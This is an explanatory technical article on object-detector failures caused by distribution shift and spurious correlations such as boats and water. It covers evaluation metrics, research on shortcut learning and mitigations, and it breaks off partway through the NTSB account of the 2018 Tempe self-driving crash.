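# Distribution shift and spurious correlations as causes of object-detector failure

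## What a detector does and how a nearby concept can be linked to its errors

An object detector is a model that takes an image and outputs boxes around the objects in it, each with a class ("boat", "car", "person") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driving systems, surveillance cameras and medical-imaging software use detectors. They learn from large sets of images in which people have drawn and labelled the correct boxes. A detector can do very well on images like those and still fail on others. For example, it might find nearly every boat in pictures of harbours and lakes but miss a large, well-lit boat in plain view on a trailer in a driveway. Most of the difference is in the boat's surroundings, which are now a trailer, a garage door and concrete instead of water.

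The detector may have missed the boat in the driveway because it used water to recognise boats. Other explanations are that the trailer may have covered part of the hull, the training photographs may have contained no trailers, or the person who labelled the picture may have drawn one box around the boat and trailer together. These explanations call for different repairs, and telling them apart requires being precise about what a detector computes and what counts as a miss.

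### From image to accepted boxes

A neural network first converts the pixels into features, a coarser grid of numbers in which each cell summarises a patch of the image and much of its surroundings. The detector uses these features to form candidates, boxes that might hold an object. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN have a separate component for this. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family produce candidates in the same pass as everything else, and many transformer-based detectors start from a fixed set of learned "queries", each of which can become a box. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a candidate as a list of numbers: the coordinates of the box, often an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box holds an object of any kind), and a probability for each class. The confidence score comes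 from these probabilities.

The detector then discards most candidates, starting with those whose confidence falls below a threshold the user chooses. It also removes duplicates, since a single boat tends to produce several overlapping candidates. The usual procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. When two boats lie side by side, this can delete the correct box for one of them. Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object and skip this step. The boxes that remain are the accepted boxes.

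A detector can miss an object because no candidate covers it, or because a candidate covers it but scores too low. Lowering the threshold recovers the object in the second case but not the first. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) point out in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, their survey of detectors moved from one setting to another, that better classification doesn't help in the first case either, because the later stages only work on the candidates they receive. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, separate the two cases by checking whether any candidate overlaps the object well enough, whatever its confidence.

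### Missed objects, false alarms and average precision

The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. With an offset of 50 pixels, it falls to 0.33. A common cut-off is 0.5, which the first pair passes and the second fails. The evaluator goes through the accepted boxes from the highest score down and matches each to an object of the same class that no earlier box has been matched to.

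A missed object, or false negative, is an object that no accepted box matches. A false alarm, or false positive, is an accepted box that matches no object of its class. A second box on an object that already has one also counts as a false alarm. A boat that the detector labels "car" is therefore both a missed boat and a false alarm for cars. *VCR* (Xu, Dhanani and colleagues, 2026), a tool for finding patterns in detector errors, divides errors more finely into boxes with the wrong class, boxes with the right class in a poor position, boxes on empty background, and objects with no box.

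Precision is the share of accepted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the threshold. Average precision (AP), the usual summary score, avoids the choice by covering all thresholds at once. The evaluator sorts all boxes of a class by confidence and goes down the list, and *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) gives the sum as

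AP = Σ precision(i) × [recall(i) − recall(i−1)]

where i is the position in the list. Benchmarks average this over classes and often over several IoU cut-offs as well.

A detector can miss more objects while its AP stays the same. Suppose a test set contains three boats, and a detector outputs four boxes with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, of which the second is a false alarm. Recall rises by a third at the first, third and fourth boxes, where precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so AP, their mean, is 0.81. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts all four boxes and finds every boat. If every score halves in new surroundings, the boxes keep their order and AP is still 0.81, but every score is now below 0.5 and the detector misses all three boats. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that any rescaling that keeps the order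 of scores within a class leaves that class's AP unchanged, provided the evaluation does not also cap the number of boxes per image.

Rarity has a similar effect. AP is computed over the whole test set and, as *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) notes, is not sensitive to performance on single images. If 2% of the boats are on trailers and the detector misses all of them, AP may fall by little more than 0.02.

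Real shifts can move scores enough to make a fixed threshold unsuitable. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) ran a person detector on photographs degraded in 17 ways. The threshold that best balanced precision and recall was about 0.27 for clean images and about 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used driving footage from clear days to choose a threshold meant to keep the share of missed objects within 20%. At night, the detector missed 28–36% of objects at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to get back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, so changing the threshold alone does not solve the night-time problem.

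Zlotnikov and colleagues reported the widest gap between the change in AP and the change in misses, after cutting objects out of their photographs and placing them on other natural backgrounds. Faster R-CNN kept 89% of its AP, but its missed objects rose by 227% at a fixed threshold of 0.25. False alarms fell by 42%, which probably helped keep precision up. Some of the contrast arises because misses start from a smaller base than recall, though a driver would care more about the rise in misses. If a detector misses 5 objects in 100 and later misses 16, its misses have risen by 220%, while its recall has fallen from 0.95 to 0.84, or 88% of the old value.

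The ranking of detectors can depend on the metric. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), YOLO11n had the best mean AP, but at a threshold of 0.05 it did worse overall than YOLOv10n and produced more false positives (920 versus 745).

### Three ways the images can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a detector's training images and that of the images it processes in use. The simplest form is covariate shift, a change in appearance in which the same kinds of scene produce different pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. If x is the image and y is its correct labels, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same.

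Class frequencies can change too. One city has more pedestrians than another, though a pedestrian looks much the same in both. A change in P(y) without a change in P(x | y) is usually called label shift.

The boat on its trailer is an example of a change in co-occurrence, meaning a change in which objects and surroundings appear together. Deshmukh and colleagues classify this as contextual shift, along with changes in layout, scale and crowding. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) isolates the case most relevant here, in which two attributes correlate in the training data but not in the test data. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a toy example in which every training square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, while the test images show all shapes in all colours. A model that sorts by colour makes no mistakes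 on the training set but fails on the test set, where colour no longer indicates shape. A spurious correlation is an association like this one, which holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere.

Most real changes of setting mix the three. Nightfall darkens the image, empties the pavements and puts headlights next to cars.

### A score for how often two things appear together

How often two objects appear together can change even if the number of images showing each one stays the same. For example, a training set of 1,000 images might have 100 that show a boat, 200 that show water and 50 that show both. If boats and water were independent, about 20 images would show both. A second set of 1,000 images might also have 100 with boats and 200 with water, but only 5 with both. A detector that depends on boats and water appearing together will struggle on the second set.

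Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) puts a number on the pairing:

NPMI(a, b) = ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ] / [ −ln p(a, b) ]

Here p(a) is the share of images that contain a, p(b) the share that contain b, and p(a, b) the share that contain both. For the first set, p(a) = 0.1, p(b) = 0.2 and p(a, b) = 0.05. The ratio inside the logarithm is 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5, its logarithm is 0.92, and −ln 0.05 is 3.00, so NPMI is about 0.31. For the second set, the same steps give −0.26. The score is 1 when a and b only appear together, is 0 when they appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and approaches −1 as p(a, b) approaches 0.

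In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) computed NPMI for all pairs of the 80 object classes in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, using about 117,000 training images. Toaster and microwave score high, toaster and car score low, and toaster and giraffe never appear together. NPMI corrects for how often each class appears. Without this correction, "person" would look like the typical companion of every object, because people appear with almost everything in COCO, while a class like toaster appears with almost nothing. The same formula works for an object and a type of scene. Zlotnikov and colleagues obtained 0.87 for pizza and pizzeria, roughly 0 for pizza and an indoor pub, and −0.18 for pizza and a Zen garden.

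In this form, NPMI depends only on whether both things appear somewhere in the image, so a pole at the far edge counts as much as one that touches the car. NPMI also describes a set of images, not a detector, so a high score means only that a detector had the opportunity to learn one thing as a cue for the other. Determining whether it did requires examining the detector's behaviour.

### Five links between a concept and an error

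A concept is a visual property that a person can name, such as an object, a part, a material, a colour or a type of scene. It is a cause of failure if adding or removing it, with all else held fixed, changes the detector's error rate. It is a correlate of failure if it accompanies errors but adding or removing it alone would not change the error rate. In the notation of causal inference, do(pole) means that someone puts a pole into the scene instead of merely finding one there. If poles cause misses, P(miss | do(pole)) differs from P(miss | do(no pole)). If poles are only a correlate of misses, those two probabilities are equal, even though P(miss | pole) and P(miss | no pole) differ.

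If a detector misses cars more often when there is a pole beside them, there are at least five possible explanations. The pole causes the misses in the first three and is only correlated with them in the last two.

1. Reliance. The detector's score for a car depends on what is next to the car. Training images mostly showed open road there, and a pole in its place, or the missing road, lowers the score.
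2. Unfamiliarity. The pole is of a kind that the training images never showed, perhaps a new design of charging post, and it produces features that the later stages handle badly.
3. Obstruction. The pole stands in front of the car and hides part of it.
4. Confounding. A third factor brings both poles and misses. Distant stretches of street have many poles in view, and distant cars are small.
5. Faulty scoring. The detector's box is fine and the reference is not. An annotator took the two halves of a car behind a pole for two cars, say, and the one correct box matches neither.

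Relying on a nearby object can help a detector. Petsiuk and colleagues covered random parts of images and recorded which coverings disturbed a given detection. Covering the ski poles disturbed the detection of skis, and covering the tap disturbed the detection of a sink, although the tap lay outside the sink's box. The tap is useful information in an ordinary kitchen, but relying on it becomes a shortcut when somebody photographs a sink in a warehouse. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation and fails when the correlation breaks. A detector can also rely on part of the object itself. Xu and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a detector that recognises cars by their wheels and fails when no wheel is visible. A pole in front of a wheel would then disrupt detection more than a pole in front of a door, and both reliance and obstruction would contribute to the error.

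Unfamiliarity is easy to confuse with reliance on a nearby concept, because an unusual nearby object is often both new to the detector and out of place. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) distinguishes patterns absent from the training data from changed correlations between features present in it. In skin-cancer classification, the study found that unseen patterns could even reduce a model's use of spurious features. This result may not carry over to detectors, but it is a reason not to treat a strange object's effect as proof of a shortcut. If any odd object in the same spot harms detection as much as the pole does, novelty is the likelier explanation.

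Obstruction by a pole may explain one real group of errors. Xu and colleagues had six machine-learning practitioners use a tool to examine the errors of a detector trained on COCO. Among cars, the worst group the tool found had a pole nearby and no road, with a mean IoU 0.22 below average. The practitioners looked at the images and saw that the pole blocked the view of the car. This is persuasive, but they did not alter the images to test it, and the detector may also rely on roads to detect cars. Moving the pole slightly to one side would help show whether obstruction was the cause, because the pole would no longer block the car but any effect of having a pole nearby would remain.

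Confounding can make a concept appear to cause errors that it has no effect on. Suppose a detector misses 5% of 800 near cars and 40% of 200 distant ones, whether or not there is a pole beside them. If 80 of the near cars and 120 of the distant ones have poles beside them, the detector misses 52 of the 200 cars with a pole (26%) and 68 of the 800 without one (8.5%). Poles appear to triple the miss rate, but removing them would not reduce the number of misses. Distance, which makes objects look smaller, is a realistic confounder. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026), on detectors that accept class names as free text, reports that scores fell short of the actual rate of correct boxes by an average of 0.38 for small objects and 0.21 for large ones. Darkness is another confounder. Given the night-time misses in Taylor and colleagues' data, anything that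 appears mainly at night, such as a lit street lamp, would accompany errors whether or not it contributed to them.

Faulty scoring turned up in the practitioners' sessions too. The worst group of boats was the one with clouds, at 0.52 below average. The practitioners judged that the clouds were not the cause. Many of the images showed boats packed closely together, which is hard for a detector, and in many the annotators had drawn a single box around several boats. Clouds were therefore linked to the errors in two ways, through crowding as a confounder and through bad reference boxes, and the tool's output alone revealed neither.

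Good results need the same scrutiny. In that study, the detector did best on a group of boats with water around them, at 0.34 above average. The practitioners noticed that this group included kayaks, which they found the detector handled easily. The detector may have relied on the water, as the example of the boat on the trailer suggests, or the water may only have happened to appear in the pictures with kayaks.

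## Why training makes detectors depend on surroundings

A detector that relies on water to recognise boats makes fewer errors on images like those it was trained on, but it misses boats in driveways. A short calculation gives the size of both effects.

### What context is worth

Suppose that one in five candidates in the training images is a boat, so the prior odds of a boat are 1:4. Two kinds of evidence can change those odds: appearance, meaning the object's own pixels, and context, meaning everything around it. If the two are independent given the class, Bayes' theorem reduces to a product:

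odds of a boat = prior odds × [P(appearance | boat) / P(appearance | other)] × [P(context | boat) / P(context | other)]

Each fraction is a likelihood ratio, the number of times more often a piece of evidence accompanies boats than other candidates. Take a small, blurred boat with an appearance ratio of 6. Water surrounds 90% of boats and 18% of other candidates, so its ratio is 0.90 / 0.18 = 5. With water, the odds are 1/4 × 6 × 5 = 7.5, a probability of 0.88. The absence of water has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.82 = 0.12, so the same boat on land has odds of 1/4 × 6 × 0.12 = 0.18, a probability of 0.15. A detector with a threshold of 0.25 therefore detects the boat on water but misses it on land.

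| Boat | Water around it | No water | Context carries no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint (appearance ratio 6) | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Clear (appearance ratio 100) | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

A detector tends to learn scores similar to these ratios because the usual classification training loss is lowest, on average, when each score equals the true probability given everything in the image. It doesn't compute the ratios explicitly.

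On the training distribution, a detector makes fewer errors if it uses the water. Among 1,000 candidates with an appearance ratio of 6, there are 600 boats and 400 other things. A detector that ignored context would give every candidate a score of 0.60 and accept them all, making 400 false alarms. A detector that uses context accepts only the candidates with water, which are 540 of the boats and 72 of the other things. It makes 72 false alarms and misses 60 boats, for a total of 132 errors.

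In a new town where water is no more common around boats than around anything else, the correct ratio for context is 1, and the correct score for the faint boat is 0.60 with or without water. The detector still multiplies by 0.12 when there is no water. If the town has no water at all, the detector rejects all 1,000 candidates, including the 600 boats.

The detector still finds the clear boat on land, because its score there is 0.75. Without water, a boat needs an appearance ratio of about 11 to reach the threshold, so the boats the detector misses are mostly small, distant, blurred or partly hidden. Context was also most useful for detecting these boats. With a stricter threshold, the detector would miss clearer boats too. At 0.8, for example, it would miss the clear boat on land.

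Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general terms in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. A predictor that uses every available cue, including cues to where the picture comes from, has the lowest error on the training distribution but can fail when the mix of settings changes. A detector can therefore depend on context even when its training procedure has no fault.

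The product rule is a simplification because appearance and context are not really independent. For example, a boat on a trailer shows its keel, which water would hide. *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation* (Son, Almutairi and Kusari, 2024) uses a version of Bayes' theorem for detectors in which the probability of an object's appearance depends on the background. Using this version would change the scores in the table, but context would still count as evidence.

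### Reliance is not the same as a lack of examples

Suppose the training set has 10,000 boats, about 1,000 of them with no water around them. That is enough for the detector to learn what the absence of water implies, so its low score for the boat in the driveway correctly reflects its training data. Doubling the data from the same source would leave the ratio at 0.12. The detector could also fail on this boat because its training data contains very few trailers.

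If only two of the 10,000 boats are on trailers, the detector has almost no examples from which to learn what a trailer implies. Its score for a boat on a trailer depends on which familiar things the trailer's features happen to resemble, and could be too high or too low. More data from the same source would help here, since a set a hundred times larger would contain about 200 boats on trailers.

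If a detector relies on water to recognize boats, its training set needs different proportions of images, such as a larger share of boats on land. Adding photographs of boats on trailers in driveways would address both this spurious correlation and distribution shift, so an improvement after retraining wouldn't show which problem the detector had.

### Why training can give context too much weight

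In the table, water barely helps to identify a boat that is clearly visible. But trained networks can depend on an easy cue even when the object alone would be enough. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises earlier work in which two properties of a cue determine whether a network uses it: predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input). Water is highly available because it covers a large area and looks much the same from one picture to the next, whereas boats range from kayaks to ferries and appear from every angle.

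Simplicity bias is a neural network's tendency to settle on the simplest feature that reduces training error. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested an extreme case, in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. Networks of several designs, on synthetic data and on images, relied only on the simplest feature, and changing the others did not affect their outputs. Real cues rarely predict the label perfectly, and the bias is less extreme when they do not. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), simple features were informative only for particular subgroups, and complex features kept some of their predictive power. The study compares this outcome to a decision tree with several levels, whereas the extreme case corresponds to a tree with one level.

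Marty and colleagues explain the bias as a trade-off between two costs. A learner has to describe a rule and then correct the rule's mistakes, and it settles on whichever rule makes the total shortest:

total cost = cost of describing the rule + number of images × average cost per image of the remaining uncertainty

Suppose a rule based on background takes 1,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per image, while a rule based on shape takes 21,000 bits and leaves 0.1. With 10,000 images, the total is 6,000 bits for the background rule and 22,000 for the shape rule. With 100,000 images, the totals are 51,000 and 31,000. The shape rule has the smaller total once there are more than 50,000 images. More varied training settings lower that threshold because they make the background rule less accurate.

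More training data can also make a detector depend more on surroundings. If a complicated cue to the setting adds information beyond the object's shape, a model will start using it once there are enough training images. With fewer images, the model ignores the cue because it takes too many bits to describe. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on handwritten digits that carried a misleading colour and a small watermark. The colour was a simple cue, while using the watermark meant memorising many arbitrary patterns. As the training set grew, the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted. It is less clear whether the theory works as well for photographs of real scenes, because it is hard to count the bits needed to describe something like a boat.

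The order in which a network learns features also matters. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a small network with one hidden layer. The true label depends on whether two binary inputs are equal or different, so neither input is informative alone. A third input agrees with the label in most examples and is much simpler to use. They proved that the network learns the third input first and that its weight grows exponentially.

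The third input then hinders learning of the true rule. In this kind of training, an example's influence on the next update depends on how wrong the network currently is about it. Once the network can use the simple cue to classify most examples correctly and confidently, those examples contribute very little, and learning slows before the network has learned the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar showed that if counterexamples are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. This happens even with enough data to learn the true rule had the cue been absent.

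However, counterexamples remain influential because the network misclassifies them by a large margin. With the standard logistic loss, an example's influence is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^m), where m is the margin by which the network classifies it correctly, and is negative if the network is wrong. This is 0.018 for a margin of 4 and 0.982 for a margin of −4. If 10 images in 100 are counterexamples, their combined influence is about six times that of the other 90. If only 1 image in 1,000 is a counterexample, its influence is about a twentieth of the combined influence of the other 999.

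This arithmetic helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict. *When Data Imbalance Helps* argues that once a shortcut has saturated (already fits nearly all the examples it can), the counterexamples can overcome the bias in sufficiently capable models. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved suppression for the case where the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. When the share stays constant, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule. It still retains the simple cue, with separate groups of neurons for each.

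Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observed a similar sequence on coloured digits in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. The network learned colour quickly at first, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the dependence on colour, which fits the calculation with the boats if the noise hides shape more than it hides colour. Training on smaller batches of images weakened the dependence.

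These results are all for classifiers, mostly on toy problems. They make it plausible that a detector would rely too much on an object's surroundings. But a detector also has to place a box around the object, and none of these studies tested whether this affects its reliance on surroundings.

### How surroundings enter a detector's features

A detector could ignore context completely only if its features described the object alone. Most of the detectors discussed here use convolutional networks, whose features also draw on the object's surroundings. Each layer computes a cell of its output from a small window of cells in the layer below, often 3 by 3, so every layer widens the cell's receptive field, the area of the image that can influence it. Once neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, each further 3-by-3 layer adds 32 pixels to the receptive field's width, so ten layers add 320. A distant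 car 40 pixels wide and high would fill less than 2% of a receptive field 320 pixels wide and high, although pixels near the centre usually have more influence than those at the edge.

Pooling also mixes object and background. A pooling layer shrinks the grid by summarising each small window in one number, and max pooling keeps only the largest value. At the edge of a car, a window might contain five cells of car with a value of 2 and four cells of road with a value of 9. Max pooling keeps the 9, so the output cell describes the road even though most of the window was car.

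Driving data add to this effect. Son and colleagues point out that road and pavement cover far more pixels than vehicles in Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes, and that roads look simple and constant. They argue that a network will therefore learn road features earlier and more easily than car features, and come to treat a road as a sign of cars.

Researchers measured this dependence by setting a detector's internal activations to zero wherever the image showed road and, in a separate test, wherever it showed sky. The detector missed more vehicles with the road removed than with the sky removed, and the loss was generally greatest for small vehicles. This matches the prediction that context matters most for faint objects. In an image from a driving simulator, another detector normally found three of four vehicles but found only one after the researchers masked the road.

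These results are suggestive, but roads touch vehicles more often than skies do. Zeroing the road also alters the detector's windows at the edges of each car, and edges make up most of a small car. The detector also never encountered a block of zeros in training. Some of the lost detections may therefore come from damage to the car's own features or from unfamiliar input, rather than from a learned link between roads and cars.

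The strength of the dependence also varied by dataset. On Cityscapes, most object classes were more strongly associated with road than with other backgrounds. On Virtual KITTI, a set of synthetic driving scenes, removing any one type of background changed the detection of at most about 3% of cars.

A detector may also use an object's position in the image as a cue. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, note that vehicles in Cityscapes tend to be near the centre of the image and pedestrians near its sides, where the pavements are. A detector could learn this arrangement and become less confident in detecting a pedestrian in the middle of the road.

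### Separating object from background with Mask Pooling

*Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (Son, Almutairi and Kusari, 2025) tested whether pooling is one source of the dependence. Its alternative, Mask Pooling, takes an extra input that marks every pixel as object or background. In each 3-by-3 window, it averages only the values of whichever type is in the majority. For the window at the edge of the car, it would pass on 2, the average of the five car cells, and discard the road.

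They put this layer near the start of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 and used Cityscapes to train detectors built on these networks. They tested the detectors on ordinary Cityscapes images and on images made by cutting out the objects and pasting them onto random backgrounds. The scores below are AP at an IoU cut-off of 0.5, averaged over classes and multiplied by 100.

| Network | Pooling | Ordinary images | Random backgrounds |
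|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 65.4 | 43.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Mask Pooling | 73.6 | 59.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Standard | 39.9 | 9.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Mask Pooling | 54.7 | 43.8 |

With standard pooling, the ResNet-50 detector kept 66% of its score on random backgrounds, and with Mask Pooling it kept 81%. For EfficientNet-B0, the figures were 23% and 80%. Separating object from background early in the network made these detectors more robust to background changes.

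The experiment provides less evidence that pooling is the cause, because the standard EfficientNet-B0 has no pooling layer at that early stage and still had by far the larger drop. Convolution alone must therefore be able to mix in enough background to cause the problem. Son and colleagues suggest that this network's larger effective receptive fields may explain why the masks helped it so much.

The masks also help the detector a great deal, because they give it the outline of every object before it starts looking. They come from the dataset's correct annotations, and the detector receives them during testing as well as training. This probably explains much of the 8-point gain that ResNet-50 made on ordinary images, where the background had not changed. When Son and colleagues enlarged the masks enough to introduce about 10% error at the boundaries, the score on those images fell from 73.6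 to 65.6, almost exactly the score with standard pooling. Shrinking the masks by a similar amount lowered it to 64.0, and errors of about 20% lowered it to between 49 and 54. To be usable, the method would need nearly perfect outlines of objects that the detector has not yet found.

Pasting objects onto random backgrounds changes how well the object matches the scene, but it also alters lighting and leaves artificial edges. Zlotnikov and colleagues built their benchmark to control object and context separately. The comparison between pooling methods is still informative because both versions of each detector were tested on the same kind of pasted images.

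### Planting a correlation and measuring the result

The clearest way to test whether training makes a detector depend on an object's surroundings is to add a correlation of known strength to the training data and then remove it from some of the test images. If the explanation above is right, a stronger correlation should raise the detector's score on test images that preserve it and lower the score on those that don't.

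Li and colleagues tested the effect of colour bias on detection, using buses and trucks. They built training sets in which 75%, 80%, 85% or 90% of trucks were white, and adjusted the colours of buses as well. As the bias rose from 75% to 90%, average precision for trucks increased by 4.2% on test images with the same bias, but fell by 21% on the original test images, which had no added bias.

Both changes are in the predicted direction, and the loss is much larger than the gain. Testing the detector only on data like its training data would have shown a small improvement. But colour here is a property of the vehicle, not its surroundings. Li and colleagues also cropped the images around the vehicles and left out images with many other objects. The experiment therefore shows that a detector can learn a planted shortcut, but not how strongly it would learn a planted background in a full scene.

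The best-controlled evidence on backgrounds comes from classifiers. In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) cut objects of ten classes out of COCO photographs and placed them on plain backgrounds, assigning each class its own colour. In one part of the training data, the background always had the colour assigned to the object's class, and in the other it had that colour with a probability of 0.7. They tested the networks on new images of the same kind, on clear objects with mismatched backgrounds, and on blurred or otherwise degraded objects with their usual backgrounds. In a second version, they used photographs of scenes instead of colours.

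| Test images | Accuracy, coloured backgrounds | Accuracy, scene backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as training | 87% | 72% |
| Clear object, mismatched background | 29% | 35% |
| Degraded object, usual background | 95% | 72% |

If the two parts of the training data are equally large, a rule based on colour alone would be right about 85% of the time on similar images. The network was right 87% of the time, which is barely better. On mismatched backgrounds, that rule would get no images right, but the network got 29% right, so it did use the objects to some extent.

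The last row shows the benefit of context. With coloured backgrounds, the network classified badly degraded objects more accurately than intact ones, because the background always matched in that test. Across 170 networks trained in different ways, accuracy on mismatched backgrounds had a correlation of −0.94 with accuracy on degraded objects when the backgrounds were colours. The correlation was −0.88 for scenes, across another 170 networks. With colours, five existing methods designed to make networks rely on the object improved accuracy on mismatched backgrounds but significantly reduced accuracy on degraded objects. With scenes, four of the five reduced accuracy on degraded objects.

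Ying and colleagues also reduced the weight on background features in the networks trained on scenes. Accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points on mismatched backgrounds and fell by 0.92 points on degraded objects. These effects are small, but both are in the direction the boat calculation predicts. A detector that ignored context entirely would find more boats in driveways but make more errors on faint boats at sea.

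In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared three kinds of planted cue. They placed small images of clothing on photographic backgrounds and linked each of the ten classes to a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. The cue matched the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. As the cue became more reliable, accuracy rose on test images that preserved the link and fell on test images with random cues.

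They then showed the networks the clothing alone and the cue alone. With the corner patch, the networks classified the cue more accurately than the clothing, even when the patch had matched the class in only half the training images. With backgrounds and tints, they did so only when the correlation was strong. A bright square in a fixed position is very easy to extract, so this supports the view that ease of extraction matters as well as reliability. It also suggests that a varied natural background may be a weaker shortcut than a fixed mark that matches the class equally often.

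The same study tested ways of training a network to use the object. The most effective was adding training images that showed only the clothing, which raised accuracy on random cues by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. This worked best for patches and for backgrounds that were strongly linked to the class. It worked less well for tints, because cutting out an object doesn't remove a tint that covers it. Other methods penalised the network when a map of influential pixels highlighted areas outside the object. These moved up to 14 percentage points more of the map onto the object but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so a map can shift towards the object while the network's decisions change little.

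### When two cues always coincide

In the experiments so far, at least some training images usually broke the correlation. If none do, the labels contain no information about which cue to use. Suppose every waterbird in a training set appears over water and every landbird over land. A rule that labels each picture by the bird and a rule that labels it by the background are then both correct on every training image. More images from the same source won't separate the two rules. Reweighting the data to emphasise counterexamples, a common remedy, can't work either, because there are none. Which cue the network uses depends on its architecture, its earlier training and its bias towards simple features.

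In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a large pretrained network on a version of Waterbirds, a standard test that pastes photographs of birds onto land and water scenes. In all 2,066 training images, waterbirds appeared on water and landbirds on land. They then tested the network on other birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and reported accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background. A rule based only on the background would score 0%, and a perfect rule based on the bird would score 100%. Ordinary training gave 51.6%, so the network had apparently used both bird and background.

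They then supplied the missing information with 64 birds, each shown once on land and once on water, without labels for bird type. They averaged the difference between the network's activations for the two versions to get a direction that represents the background. During training, they penalised the network for making its output depend on that direction. Accuracy for the worst combination of bird type and background rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty.

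The paired images worked because people had decided that the classifier should ignore the background. If the pairs had kept the background and swapped the bird, the same procedure could have produced a background classifier. The intended rule came from people's decision rather than the training labels, and to make that decision, someone first had to suspect that the classifier was relying on the background.

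These experiments used a classifier, which receives one label per picture. A detector also learns from candidates on empty water, which it must reject. Those candidates rule out the rule that water means boat, but not a rule that requires both a boat's shape and water around it. If every boat in the training set is on water, that rule and one based on shape alone agree on every boat, and they can differ only on things that look like boats on land. In the boat calculation, raising the share of boats with water from 90% to 100% makes the likelihood ratio for land zero, so no appearance, however clear, is enough to identify a boat there. A real detector would not go quite that far, since its scores rarely reach zero, but nothing in its training images would count against requiring water. Correcting this would require adding boats on land or imposing the preference for shape in some other way.

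## Failures of deployed driving systems and what incident reports establish

Researchers who plant a correlation in an experiment know the cause and can measure its effect, but crash investigators must infer the cause from the effect. To tell whether a learned correlation contributed to a crash, they would need to know what was in the scene, what the perception system output, and what it would have output in other surroundings. Incident reports usually describe the scene well and the output less well, and they almost never establish what the output would have been in other surroundings. Several of the incidents below are consistent with a system having relied on an object's usual surroundings, but nobody has shown this for any of them.

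### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. The woman wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. Street lamps lit the road, and the nearest crosswalk was 116 metres away.

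The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software gave each object one of four labels (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted where the object would go. Uber gave the investigators the recorded data, from which they reconstructed this sequence for the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
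| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

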